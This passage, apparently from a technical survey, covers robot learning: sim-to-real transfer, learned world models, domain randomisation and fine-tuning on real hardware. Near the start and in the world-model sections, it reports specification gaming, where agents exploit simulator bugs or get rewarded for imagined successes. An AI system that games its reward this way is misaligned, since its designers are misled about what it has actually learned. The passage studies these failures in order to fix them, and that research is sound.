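The theorems show that exploitable errors exist, but not that training finds them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected cases where training did find them, many described in the researchers' own words. Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulation let players move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

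*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Learned simulators also have errors that a policy can exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player for the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network that imitated the game. In early experiments, the player learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, and even made fireballs go out as they were forming. This doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually takes the model into situations far from its training data, where its predictions are wrong.

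Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about the world, not the bug itself. Designers can make the same mistake without a simulator. Dharna and colleagues give an example from electronics. Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary search on real hardware, looking for a circuit that produced a steady signal. The search found a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, and the receiver would presumably have failed in a room without them.

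These stories are memorable because they are odd, so they don't show how often such exploits occur when engineers train a robot for real use. Their faults are also obvious on video. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a fault that is much harder to see. They recorded every physics step while existing policies carried out tasks in simulations that used the PhysX engine. In one attempt, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out of the basket.

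The engine had reported that the can was inside the basket's wall. In 99 such events, the reported overlap was typically about 2 centimetres, but in the cases the researchers traced, the two surfaces were typically 1.5 centimetres apart. A fixed threshold in the collision software mishandled the small pieces that make up a thin wall. The engine then removed the false overlap in one step, which launched the can.

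An event like this occurred in 40 of one policy's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, but in only 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts instead of 89. An engine can therefore be accurate almost everywhere and very wrong in one place, and an average over all steps would hardly show it.

Zhou and colleagues were testing finished policies, so the policies were not learning to use the fault. But 19 successful attempts on the five tasks also included an event of this kind, and a can thrown into the air sometimes lands back in the basket. A robot trained in this simulator could therefore be rewarded for lucky outcomes that would never happen in a real kitchen.

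### Better predictions, worse walking

Developers usually check a learned simulator by how accurately it predicts the next step of a recording. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested whether this accuracy is informative about the policies trained in the simulator. Singh used a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in which policies train for 100 simulated steps (2 seconds) at a time.

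One-step tests did not show how badly deleting weights damaged the network's longer predictions. Singh deleted the smallest 30% of the weights in rebuilt versions of the network and compared their predictions with a forecast of no change. The reduced networks kept 90% of their advantage over that forecast at one step and 39% at 2 seconds. At 7.4 seconds, they were worse than the forecast.

Singh then trained policies and tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo model that stood in for the real robot. Singh made 18 versions of the published world model by training it a little further on data from the MuJoCo robot. All 18 predicted that robot better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but with 13 of them, most of the policies failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to make the simulator unsuitable for training policies.

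Singh found a likely reason in other simulators, trained from scratch on a recording of faultless walking. Because the recording contained no falls, these simulators predicted falls in at most 0.2% of the imagined episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 of their test episodes. The policies had also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a good walking policy does, into situations where nobody had checked the simulators' predictions.

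More varied data did not solve the problem. Singh trained another simulator on 6 million steps, including some from clumsy policies and random movements. The reward includes a penalty when several predictions of the next state disagree, which is meant to discourage the policy from entering unfamiliar situations. With this simulator, the penalty outweighed anything the robot could earn by walking, so the policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in training the simulator.

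A better check was to take a policy that could already walk and test it in each simulator. Ranking the original simulator and its 18 versions by this policy's performance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how well the policies trained in them walked. But a team building its first simulator may have no such policy, and the test may only measure how much each version differs from the original.

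This is one person's study of one robot with one gait, done without hardware. The policies trained only briefly, so even the best ones fell in about a third or more of their episodes. Accuracy was still of some use. Among nine versions of the simulator that differed only in how much Singh had compressed them, the three that produced walking policies also had the smallest prediction errors. The study shows that short-range accuracy can be misleading, especially when the recordings leave out failures.

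### Training the simulator against its own exploits

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proposes judging a simulator by the policy whose return it gets most wrong. Training the simulator becomes a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose returns in reality and in the simulator differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference.

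A simulator that is good by this standard can be poor at prediction. Suppose a television in the restaurant shows static. A network trained to predict the whole camera image uses much of its capacity on the screen, which has no effect on the robot's return. A simulator can leave out the screen and still meet the standard.

Searching through all policies would take too long, so Dann and colleagues convert the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The policy still acts in the real world, but its reward is the simulator's prediction error at each step, measured as a Wasserstein distance. It therefore learns to go where the simulator is wrong. They prove that the largest possible gap in return is at most γL times the best score on this new task, where L is the most that value can change per unit of distance. They use the policy to collect data, train the simulator on the data,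 and repeat the process.

The method was tested on five simulated systems whose training data under-represented difficult situations such as ground contact. Prediction errors in those situations were 1.55 to 2.2 times smaller than with standard training. On one system, a pendulum, the average error over all situations increased because the method had moved effort from easy situations to hard ones.

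In a second experiment, each method had a million steps in the "real" environment to build its simulator, and a new policy then trained only in that simulator. The policies did almost as well as possible on all four tasks with the new method, but failed on three with the standard one. The two methods differed both in how they collected data and in how they trained the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

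The "real" environment in these tests was itself a simulator. In the first experiment, the researchers could also ask for the outcome of any action from any state, which is impossible with a physical robot. On hardware, the error-seeking policy would have to reach those states itself. For a legged robot, the states that a simulator gets most wrong probably include stumbles and falls, so the robot would have to be allowed to fall while collecting data.

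## Making simulators good enough in practice

By the worst-case limits, an ordinary physics engine is safe to train in for only a fraction of a second, yet policies trained in such engines walk, climb stairs and fly on real hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues account for this by separating the reality gap from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between one policy's return in the simulator and its return in reality:

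performance gap = |Ĵ(π) − J(π)|

Engineers want a policy that scores well in the simulator and keeps its score on the robot. A policy that tolerates the simulator's errors has a small performance gap between the two, but it can still score badly in both, as a tray robot does if it never leaves the kitchen door and scores 0 each time. Engineers correct the simulator where they can, and train policies to cope with the errors that remain.

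### Four sources of error

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the differences into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

Dynamics covers how the robot and the objects around it move. Designers easily overlook the battery's effect on this movement. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load and changes with temperature and age. Few simulators model this effect, so a legged robot that has learned to jump at the limit of its motors may fall short near the end of a charge.

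Many simulators model sensor error by adding random noise of a fixed size to every reading. A real depth camera makes larger errors at longer distances and returns no data for whole patches along the edges of objects. Averaging a few readings removes most of the simulated noise, but it does little about a patch missing from every image.

Actuation is the step from a command to a movement. Most simulators let a motor produce the requested torque almost at once. Real motors and gears respond late and have some play, and the manufacturer's software may filter commands in ways the robot's engineers can't inspect.

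System design covers everything around the policy, such as the wireless link. Many real robots slow down and stop if messages stop arriving, and some have virtual walls that they may not cross. Simulators almost never include these features, so a safety stop can widen the reality gap by putting the robot in situations that never occurred in training.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

*System identification* means measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator until it matches. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) did this for a model race car in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*. An expert drove the car manually for 36 minutes, sometimes sliding it, while a tracking system recorded its position 100 times a second. The researchers then gave the same commands to a simulated car and compared its movement with the recording over stretches of 85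 readings, or almost a second. Comparing stretches instead of single steps exposes errors that build up over time. An optimiser adjusted properties such as tyre grip to reduce the difference.

They also modelled the motors. If δ is the angle of the front wheels and δ_ref is the angle the policy asks for, then

rate of change of δ = (δ_ref − δ)/T

where T is a delay that they estimated from the recording. If T were a tenth of a second, the wheels would complete about 63% of a requested turn in the first tenth of a second. A policy trained with this model learned to start steering early. It averaged 5.77 seconds per lap on the real track, compared with 6.79 for a policy trained without the motor model. Its best lap was also 0.29 seconds faster than that of an expert human driver. The policy without the motor model strayed off the track less, though, so in this case the missing delay cost speed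 and not safety.

Another of their tests shows that a simulated score can be a poor guide to real performance. One policy set wheel speed directly, another set how fast that speed changed, and both did equally well in simulation. On the real track, the first often ran more than 20 centimetres over the edge and couldn't complete ten laps without crashing.

Recordings don't always determine the right settings. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot arm pushing a block, where strong resistance could mean a heavy block, high friction or both. Some methods therefore estimate a range of settings that would explain the data. If no settings fit because the simulator's equations leave something out, engineers can train a network to predict the remaining error and add its output to the simulator. Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for the aerodynamic forces on a fast drone.

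The real robot can also change after the simulator has been fitted to it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose camera sat on a flexible mount and shifted with every crash or repair. After each one, the team flew the course with one of their slower policies. A program then adjusted the camera angles in the drone's software until the predicted outlines of the gates matched those in the recorded images.

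### What randomisation buys and what it costs

Domain randomisation deals with errors that remain after a simulator has been fitted to a robot. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured its effect on real racing drones. They fitted a simulator to each drone, then multiplied each physical property by a random factor during training (between 0.9 and 1.1 for 10% randomisation). They also trained one policy on ranges wide enough to cover two drones of different sizes. Each policy flew the smaller drone three times, with 12 seconds per flight to pass through as many gates as possible.

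| Randomisation | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 or 39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 or 36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 42 | 31 |

Without randomisation, the policy failed on the real drone despite an excellent simulated score. With 10% randomisation, the policy performed just as well in simulation and did best in reality. With 30%, the performance gap was smallest, but the drone flew more slowly. The policy for both drones was slower still, but it could fly both, whereas in simulation the policies for one drone crashed almost every time on the other.

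The loss of speed comes from using one policy for every case. Suppose the tray robot, returning with an empty tray, must always be able to stop within 10 centimetres. Its top speed is then √(2μgd), where μ is the friction between wheels and floor, g is the acceleration of gravity and d is the stopping distance. It can drive at 1.25 metres per second on a floor with μ = 0.8, but only 0.63 on one with μ = 0.2. A robot that can't tell the floors apart has to drive at 0.63 everywhere, half the speed the better floor allows.

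This caution isn't guaranteed, because training still maximises average reward. If slippery floors are rare and the collision penalty is small, the robot may learn to drive fast and occasionally slide into somebody.

More randomisation can also make a robot less accurate. When Czechmanowski and colleagues randomised only the friction of their race car, the laps became slower and the car left the track less. When they also randomised the car's mass, weight distribution and other properties, the laps became slower and the car left the track more than with friction alone. They settled on varying the friction with a standard deviation of just 2%. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of randomisation ranges for a humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow set, 0.20 with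 the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising only those that remain uncertain. It also warns against combinations of properties that no real robot could have, because they can teach the policy to ignore differences that matter. The order of training can also reduce the drawbacks of randomisation. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* starts with no variation and widens all the ranges by one hundredth of their final width whenever a simulated robot finishes an episode upright and close to the commanded speed. After a failure, it narrows them by the same amount. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) instead uses the designer's desired gait in the simulator to guide a policy trained with heavy randomisation, and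 reports more accurate walking speeds on a real robot.

None of this helps with a property that nobody has thought to vary. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoids learned to walk in the style of recorded human movements. Their gaits worked in simulation, and the fault showed only on the real robots, which often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle because the policies kept the ankles too stiff. The researchers fixed this with a simple change. They added bumps to the simulated ground, but only in the second half of training, so that the robots could first learn the style on a flat floor.

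### Policies that adapt to what they sense

The tray robot would not have to drive slowly everywhere if it could tell which floor it was on. *Rapid motor adaptation*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, trains a policy to adjust to its conditions in two stages. In the first stage, the simulator gives the policy a summary of hidden properties such as friction and weight, and the policy learns to act differently for different values. In the second, another network learns to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. For example, if the wheels turn further than the robot travels, the floor is probably slippery. On a real robot, the policy uses this estimate because the true values are not available.

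Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute their race car's caution to the lack of such a memory. Ferede and colleagues tested the idea on simulated drones by giving some policies a record of recent actions or states and others the true physical properties, but none did clearly better than the simple policy. They call this unexpected and suggest that longer training might change it. The result may be specific to their drones, but it shows that a policy doesn't necessarily make good use of extra information.

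Adaptation also requires evidence, which can come too late to prevent an accident. For example, a robot carrying trays in a restaurant might learn that the floor is wet only by sliding on it, when it may already be sliding towards a diner.

### Where transfer works and where it remains hard

Drone racing is one of the clearest successes. In April 2025, Bahnam and colleagues' drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones, then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It flew two laps through 11 gates at up to 100 kilometres an hour, using one camera and motion sensors on board. The policy controlling its motors had learned entirely in simulation. None of the champions recorded a finishing time in their heats against the drone, and the drone did not record one in the final, so the tournament tested speed more than reliability.

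The most reliable of the team's policies, trained mostly with 50% randomisation, succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). Most of the failures came from hardware faults or from tests during development. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, so a team that checked only lap times would have concluded that it was accurate. Its crash predictions were poor because it didn't accurately model errors in the drone's position estimates from camera images.

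Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on the robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A value near 1 means that an improvement in simulation usually carries over to the robot. For a robot near people, it would make sense to calculate the correlation separately for speed and for accidents.

Walking also transfers well from simulation to real robots, because a robot can often correct a slightly wrong step with the next one. Humanoids, for example, have learned to climb stairs after a few hours of simulated training.

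Simulator errors matter more when a robot handles objects. Simulators usually reduce contact to a few points with simple forces and replace detailed shapes with rougher ones. Real materials deform, friction depends on how fast surfaces slide, and an object can stick one moment and slip the next. A small error in friction may determine whether a glass stays in the gripper. Engineers can reduce the effect by moving the robot slowly, which makes forces and delays matter less, but the job takes longer.

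Simulating cluttered scenes also requires realistic images. Reflections, lens distortion and unusual lighting are hard to simulate, so many teams give the policy depth measurements instead of colour pictures. This narrows the gap between simulation and reality but loses information, such as the text on a label.

People remain the hardest thing to simulate. Engineers can measure a floor's friction and vary it by 30% in the simulator, but they have no comparable way to measure how diners react to a robot. Even other machines can be a problem. In a four-drone race, the champion drone finished third because it had no way to avoid the others.

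### Simulators learned from video

Building a simulator by hand is hardest for scenes with cloth, food or clutter, so some researchers instead train one, called a world model, on recordings. Most world models are video generators that take recent camera images and a planned series of robot movements and produce the images that should follow. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first used these models to compare a few candidate actions, and later to train policies by reinforcement learning. Training is the riskier use. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned simulator may rank existing policies well and still be unsafe to train in, because training can exploit its errors.

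*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. If a gripper closes just beside a banana, the video model may still show the banana rising with it. A second network that checks the images for success then rewards the attempt, and training reinforces the movement that missed. This error is more likely late in a long episode because the model builds each new clip on images it generated, so small mistakes accumulate. It also becomes more likely as the policy improves, since the new policy makes movements that are rare in the model's training data.

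WoVR starts from a vision-language-action model that has learned by imitation, and improves it in several steps:

1. The original policy attempts the tasks, and the video model trains on the recordings. To limit drift, the model always sees the first image of the episode along with the most recent ones.
2. The policy practises inside the video model. Some imagined attempts begin at the start of the task, and others begin from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail. The model then has to predict only the decisive moments, with little time for errors to build up.
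3. The improved policy makes a further set of real attempts, and the video model trains on these too.
4. The policy practises again in the updated model.

The third step matters because imagined success can rise while real success lags. Jiang and colleagues saw this in their training curves, and the two measures matched more closely after they updated the video model.

WoVR was tested on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with the benchmark's physics engine standing in for the real world. Every method that went beyond imitation could use 2,500 attempts in the benchmark for each group of ten tasks. The table gives average success rates.

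| Method | One demonstration per task | All demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in the benchmark | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier method with a video model | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

Learning directly from so few attempts barely helped, but using them to build a simulator helped a great deal. The longest tasks remained difficult. After one demonstration, WoVR raised the success rate on them from 13.8% to 35.8%, and WMPO didn't raise it.

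Further tests on two of the four groups measured what each part contributed. Imitation alone reached 50.0%. Practice in a video model built from 1,500 attempts by the original policy raised this to 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the same policy gained only 1.7 points, but using the improved policy for those 1,000 attempts raised the result to 82.5%. Removing the starts near critical moments lowered that to 79.7%. Most of the gain thus came from having a usable video model, and the two safeguards added a few points each.

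On real robots, WoVR raised the average success rate from 51.1% to 80.0% on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on three tasks with the AgileX Piper, a cheaper and less precise arm. Each task had 30 attempts. The Franka picked up a banana and put it on a plate 26 times, up from 11, but the Piper folded a towel only 6 times, up from 3. With a stronger starting policy, the Piper's average rose from 34.4% to 56.7%. These improvements are large, but the towel results show that soft objects remain difficult even with a learned simulator.

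Video models are also slower than physics engines, which can simulate thousands of robots at once. WoVR's model generates 23 frames a second, and the real robots were recorded at ten, so one copy of the model runs a little over twice as fast as real time.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the video model fixed and try to detect its errors. They train a network to estimate how unreliable each imagined clip is, by comparing generated clips with recordings of what really happened after the same actions. During practice, the policy receives

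new reward = (1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward, H is the estimated unreliability from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.3, an apparent success in a clip with H = 0.5 earns 0.85 points instead of 1. The formula can only lower the reward for apparent successes. If the video model wrongly shows a failure, R is already 0 and stays there.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%. WoVR reached 60.9%, but Chen and colleagues ran it without the step that retrains the video model, so the comparison does not test the full method. On a real G1 humanoid, the starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. The difference of three attempts between WoVR and HaWMPO could easily be chance.

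### Errors that look like success

For safety, a false success is usually worse than a false failure. Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time on the real robot, and the video model shows a tenth of its failures as successes, so its imagined success rate is 73%. Another policy succeeds only 50% of the time, but it moves in a way that makes 60% of its failures look like successes, so its imagined rate is 80%. Training will favor the second policy. If the model instead showed successes as failures at the same rates, the second policy would look worse than it is, and training would favor the first.

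Video models tend to show robots succeeding when they would really fail, because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct this without recording more failures on real robots. They shift the end point of a recorded movement, so that the gripper may close in the wrong place, and have the video model predict the result. Nobody knows exactly what would have happened, but people can spot errors such as an object rising without being held. The researchers collect such judgements on thousands of generated videos, train a second network to imitate them, and use its scores as the reward for training the video model.

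That reward is also a proxy, and the second network disagreed with people about physical interactions in 17% of test videos. As an independent check, three people rated predictions for 160 altered movements without knowing which model had made them. The number of videos with faulty interactions fell from 77 (48%) to 10 (6%).

Li and colleagues also tested whether DreamTrue could predict how well policies would do. Four policies made 240 attempts at two-armed tasks in a physics simulator. The simulator's results, 96 successes and 144 failures, served as the true outcomes. DreamTrue and a rival model, Ctrl-World, each generated videos of the same attempts from the recorded movements, and people judged whether the videos showed success.

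| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in predicted success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Overall bias towards success | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false successes. The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to training on altered movements, since the two models also differ in other ways.

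DreamTrue showed 12 of the 144 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. These errors nearly cancel, which is why the overall bias is only 0.4 points. That is good enough for estimating an average success rate, but underrating a few good deliveries doesn't make a robot safer if the model misses failures such as spilling hot soup on a guest.

DreamTrue also evaluates everything from images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when something blocks the view, the model may produce a video that looks right but is physically wrong, and the second network may reward it.

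## Learning on real robots

Practice on a real robot avoids the errors of physics engines and video models because the outcome of every attempt is real. A few minutes or hours of practice can now make a robot much more reliable at some tasks. But the robot nearly always needs some skill before it starts practicing, and that skill comes from a simulator or from people.

### From grasping farms to human corrections

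One early approach had many robots practise side by side. QT-Opt, a 2018 system for picking up objects, learned from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). If each grasp took 10 seconds, one arm working nonstop would have needed 67 days. Grasping suits this approach because each attempt is short and a dropped object usually does no harm.

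Later work needed much less practice. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reported that a four-legged robot learned to walk in 20 minutes. With HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues, 2024), a robot learning to handle objects starts from a few demonstrations, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits this line of work with teaching robots difficult tasks quickly, but points out that each policy can do only one task.

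### Why more training can make a robot worse

A robot trained in a simulator often gets worse when it starts training on the hardware. As and colleagues investigated this in more than 100 training runs on three real robots. An arm had to pick up a cube using a small greyscale camera image, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, and a model race car had to park at a given spot as quickly as possible.

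All three robots did well in simulation. On hardware, the arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking spot. The Go1 also had difficulties, partly because As and colleagues had deliberately narrowed the range of speeds it practised in simulation. They did this because a policy trained on the full range already walked well.

They used a standard off-policy algorithm with two networks. The *critic* estimates the Q-value of each action, and the policy shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly. When training moves to the real robot, the two can mislead each other:

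1. The critic learned in simulation what each action is worth. On the real floor, the same action can turn out differently. The car brakes where it always did and slides past its spot, so the critic's estimate for that action is too high.
2. The policy follows the critic, so each update favours the actions that the critic overrates most.
3. The changed policy takes the robot into situations that rarely came up in simulation, where the critic is even less accurate.
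4. The next records come from those situations. The critic now has to learn about them before it has corrected its earlier errors, and the cycle repeats.

As and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated car whose physics changed slightly between the two phases. The critic overrated more and more of the car's actions as its driving deteriorated.

They also derived an approximate limit on how far the critic's errors can distort one update of the policy:

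distortion ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e

Here e is the critic's error relative to the best estimates it could reach with the current data. Each critic update multiplies that error by at most q, which is assumed to be below 1, and the critic gets M updates before the policy changes. C measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy, and β is the policy's learning rate.

If q is 0.9 and both networks update together (M = 1), 90% of the critic's error remains when the policy changes. With M = 20, only 12% remains. A lower β reduces the damage further. The formula holds only when the critic is fairly close to the right values, so it explains why updating the policy more slowly helps but can't guarantee that a particular robot will be stable.

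### A recipe for continuing on hardware

The recipe that worked on all three robots uses only standard parts:

- Train first in thousands of randomised simulations. Go1 policies trained in 128 copies and in 8,192 copies scored about the same in simulation, but the first was much less stable on the real robot.
- Keep old records. At first, half of each batch comes from earlier experience and half from the current run, and the share of new records then rises to 100%. Records from the simulator describe slightly wrong physics, but they make the change more gradual for the critic.
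- If the old records aren't available, run the simulator-trained policy for a few episodes without changing it, and begin learning from those. As and colleagues used 20 episodes for the arm and five for each of the other robots.
- Update the policy only once for every 20 updates of the critic, and with a lower learning rate.
- Carry over the internal state of the learning algorithm from the simulator instead of resetting it.

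The slower policy updates made the clearest difference. Without them, none of the three robots improved, even when training began with records from the unchanged policy. Those initial records mattered for the Go1 and the car, but the arm learned without them.

With the full method, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts, or about 83 seconds of driving. Reusing records from earlier runs of the same task also sped up training.

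These robots still needed a simulator, but it only had to produce a policy that came close to succeeding. They also needed shaped rewards. The arm earned reward for approaching the cube, lifting it and moving it towards the goal. The car earned a reward at each step equal to the reduction in its distance to the parking spot, plus a bonus for being within 30 centimetres of it. The distance term has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the same nearly potential-based form as the hint in the corridor example. The rewards had little to do with safety, and a person had to watch the robots as well as reset them.

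### A label instead of a formula

A large pretrained model can get its starting skill from people, without a simulator. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6* how Physical Intelligence trained such a model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The model had first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Their method, RECAP, is the one Hausman and Springenberg outlined, in which people label the robot's attempts and sometimes take over.

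The reward is based on a person's verdict on whether the whole attempt succeeded, so nobody has to write reward terms for details such as how to hold a shirt. The robot loses 1 point per step, plus a large amount, C, at the end if the attempt fails. In a successful attempt, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

A second network learns to predict this value, and its predictions show which actions helped. Suppose it predicts that the tray robot will need 300 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 230 more. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer to finishing, so those actions have an *advantage* of 20. If the network had predicted 270 more, the advantage would have been −20.

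The model then learns to imitate every recorded action, good or bad, along with a label showing whether the action's advantage was above a threshold. In use, the model is always given the high-advantage label, so it produces the kind of action that was associated with good progress. This lets it learn from old data and from failures. Amin and colleagues found that PPO, trained on the same data, stayed stable only when each update changed the policy very little, and that it performed far worse than RECAP.

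Four robots collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts in each of two rounds, without any human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end the robots folded 50% more shirts per hour. Box assembly was harder, and each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. On espresso and varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled the output and roughly halved the failures, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

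The reward is simple, but it has a fault similar to the one that Knox and colleagues found in driving. Applied literally with C = 1,000, the formula gives the tray robot about −1,100 if it hits somebody after 100 steps and the attempt ends there, and about −1,600 if it waits in the kitchen until its 600 steps run out. A policy that starts from careful demonstrations is unlikely to learn to crash on purpose, but this reward does not favor being late over crashing.

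### Ten minutes of practice

Large models are also slow to respond. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Act While Waiting* that a widely used one takes about 100 milliseconds to generate its next movements on an ordinary graphics card, and that others take over 300. At half a metre per second, the tray robot travels 5 to 15 centimetres in that time, so it acts on outdated information. What happens next then depends on more than the state its policy saw, and standard reinforcement learning can fail to learn anything. Zhu and colleagues address this by also giving the learner the commands the robot will carry out while the model computes.

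*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adds a small, fast network to a large vision-language-action model. The large model proposes several movements, the small network adjusts them using the latest camera images, and a critic picks the best. The adjustments have a fixed maximum size, which keeps the robot close to what the large model learned from demonstrations. On four tasks that need quick reactions, including balancing a ball and kicking one in table football, the average success rate rose from 42% to 97% with at most ten minutes of practice on the real robot. No person intervened during training, and the only reward was for success.

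Such short training times depend on a narrow task and a policy that already succeeds fairly often. Zhu and colleagues write that the most promising results in this field are still limited to "constrained, lab-like settings".

### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involve restocking a shop, and the other four take three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. At 30 commands a second, a five-minute attempt has 9,000 steps. The only reward is 1 point at the end of a successful attempt.

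The policy first learned from human demonstrations. It then trained on recordings that also included failed attempts by earlier policies and sessions in which people deliberately explored what can go wrong. The fleet then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data. People took over when they judged it necessary.

To learn from such mixed data, Wang and colleagues use a network to predict the range of values that recorded actions had in a given situation. They use a point within that range as the training target, and a lower point when the prediction is uncertain. The average score on the long tasks after fleet practice was 0.91 with this method and 0.78 with the more usual single estimate.

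| Training method | Shop tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, with fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The overall figure of 95% combines success rates with partial-credit scores. For the shop tasks, the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, which have five to eight stages, evaluators gave each stage 1 point, half a point for a minor flaw or one retry, or 0, and averaged the stages. If every stage independently succeeded 91% of the time, the robot would complete all of them in 47% to 62% of attempts. Failures probably cluster in some attempts, so the true completion rate may be higher, but it could still be well below 91%.

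The central computer sent the robots a new version of the policy after every 50 training steps, so no version was in use long enough to test thoroughly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety while the robots are working.

### Ninety-six robots

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe Collective Experience Learning, in which a shared policy improves by imitating the fleet's own successful attempts. The method has no value estimate and no penalty for failure, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

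Imitating only the successful attempts can still improve a policy. Suppose a robot uses two grips equally often, and grip A succeeds 90% of the time and grip B 60%, for an overall success rate of 75%. Grip A accounts for 0.45/0.75 = 60% of the successes, so a robot that imitates them will use A 60% of the time and succeed 78% of the time. A second round raises the success rate to 81%. Yu and colleagues prove that when the attempts come from the current policy, a small update of this kind moves the policy in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The proof doesn't cover attempts stored from older policies.

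On a phone-packaging task, the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, but after 16 robots practised by imitating only successful attempts, the rate was 64.2%. The full method also uses the failures. It takes up to three seconds of recording from just before an attempt failed and finds the ten most similar stretches in the successful attempts. It extends each stretch by a second on either side and trains on them more often. The robot therefore spends more of its training on what successful attempts did in the situations where it tends to fail. With this addition, the same 16 robots reached 86.7%.

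The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and then from human corrections. Yu and colleagues tested each final policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before fleet practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
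| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The final policies also did better than people who operated the robots by remote control. On phone packaging, for example, the operators succeeded 75.0% of the time.

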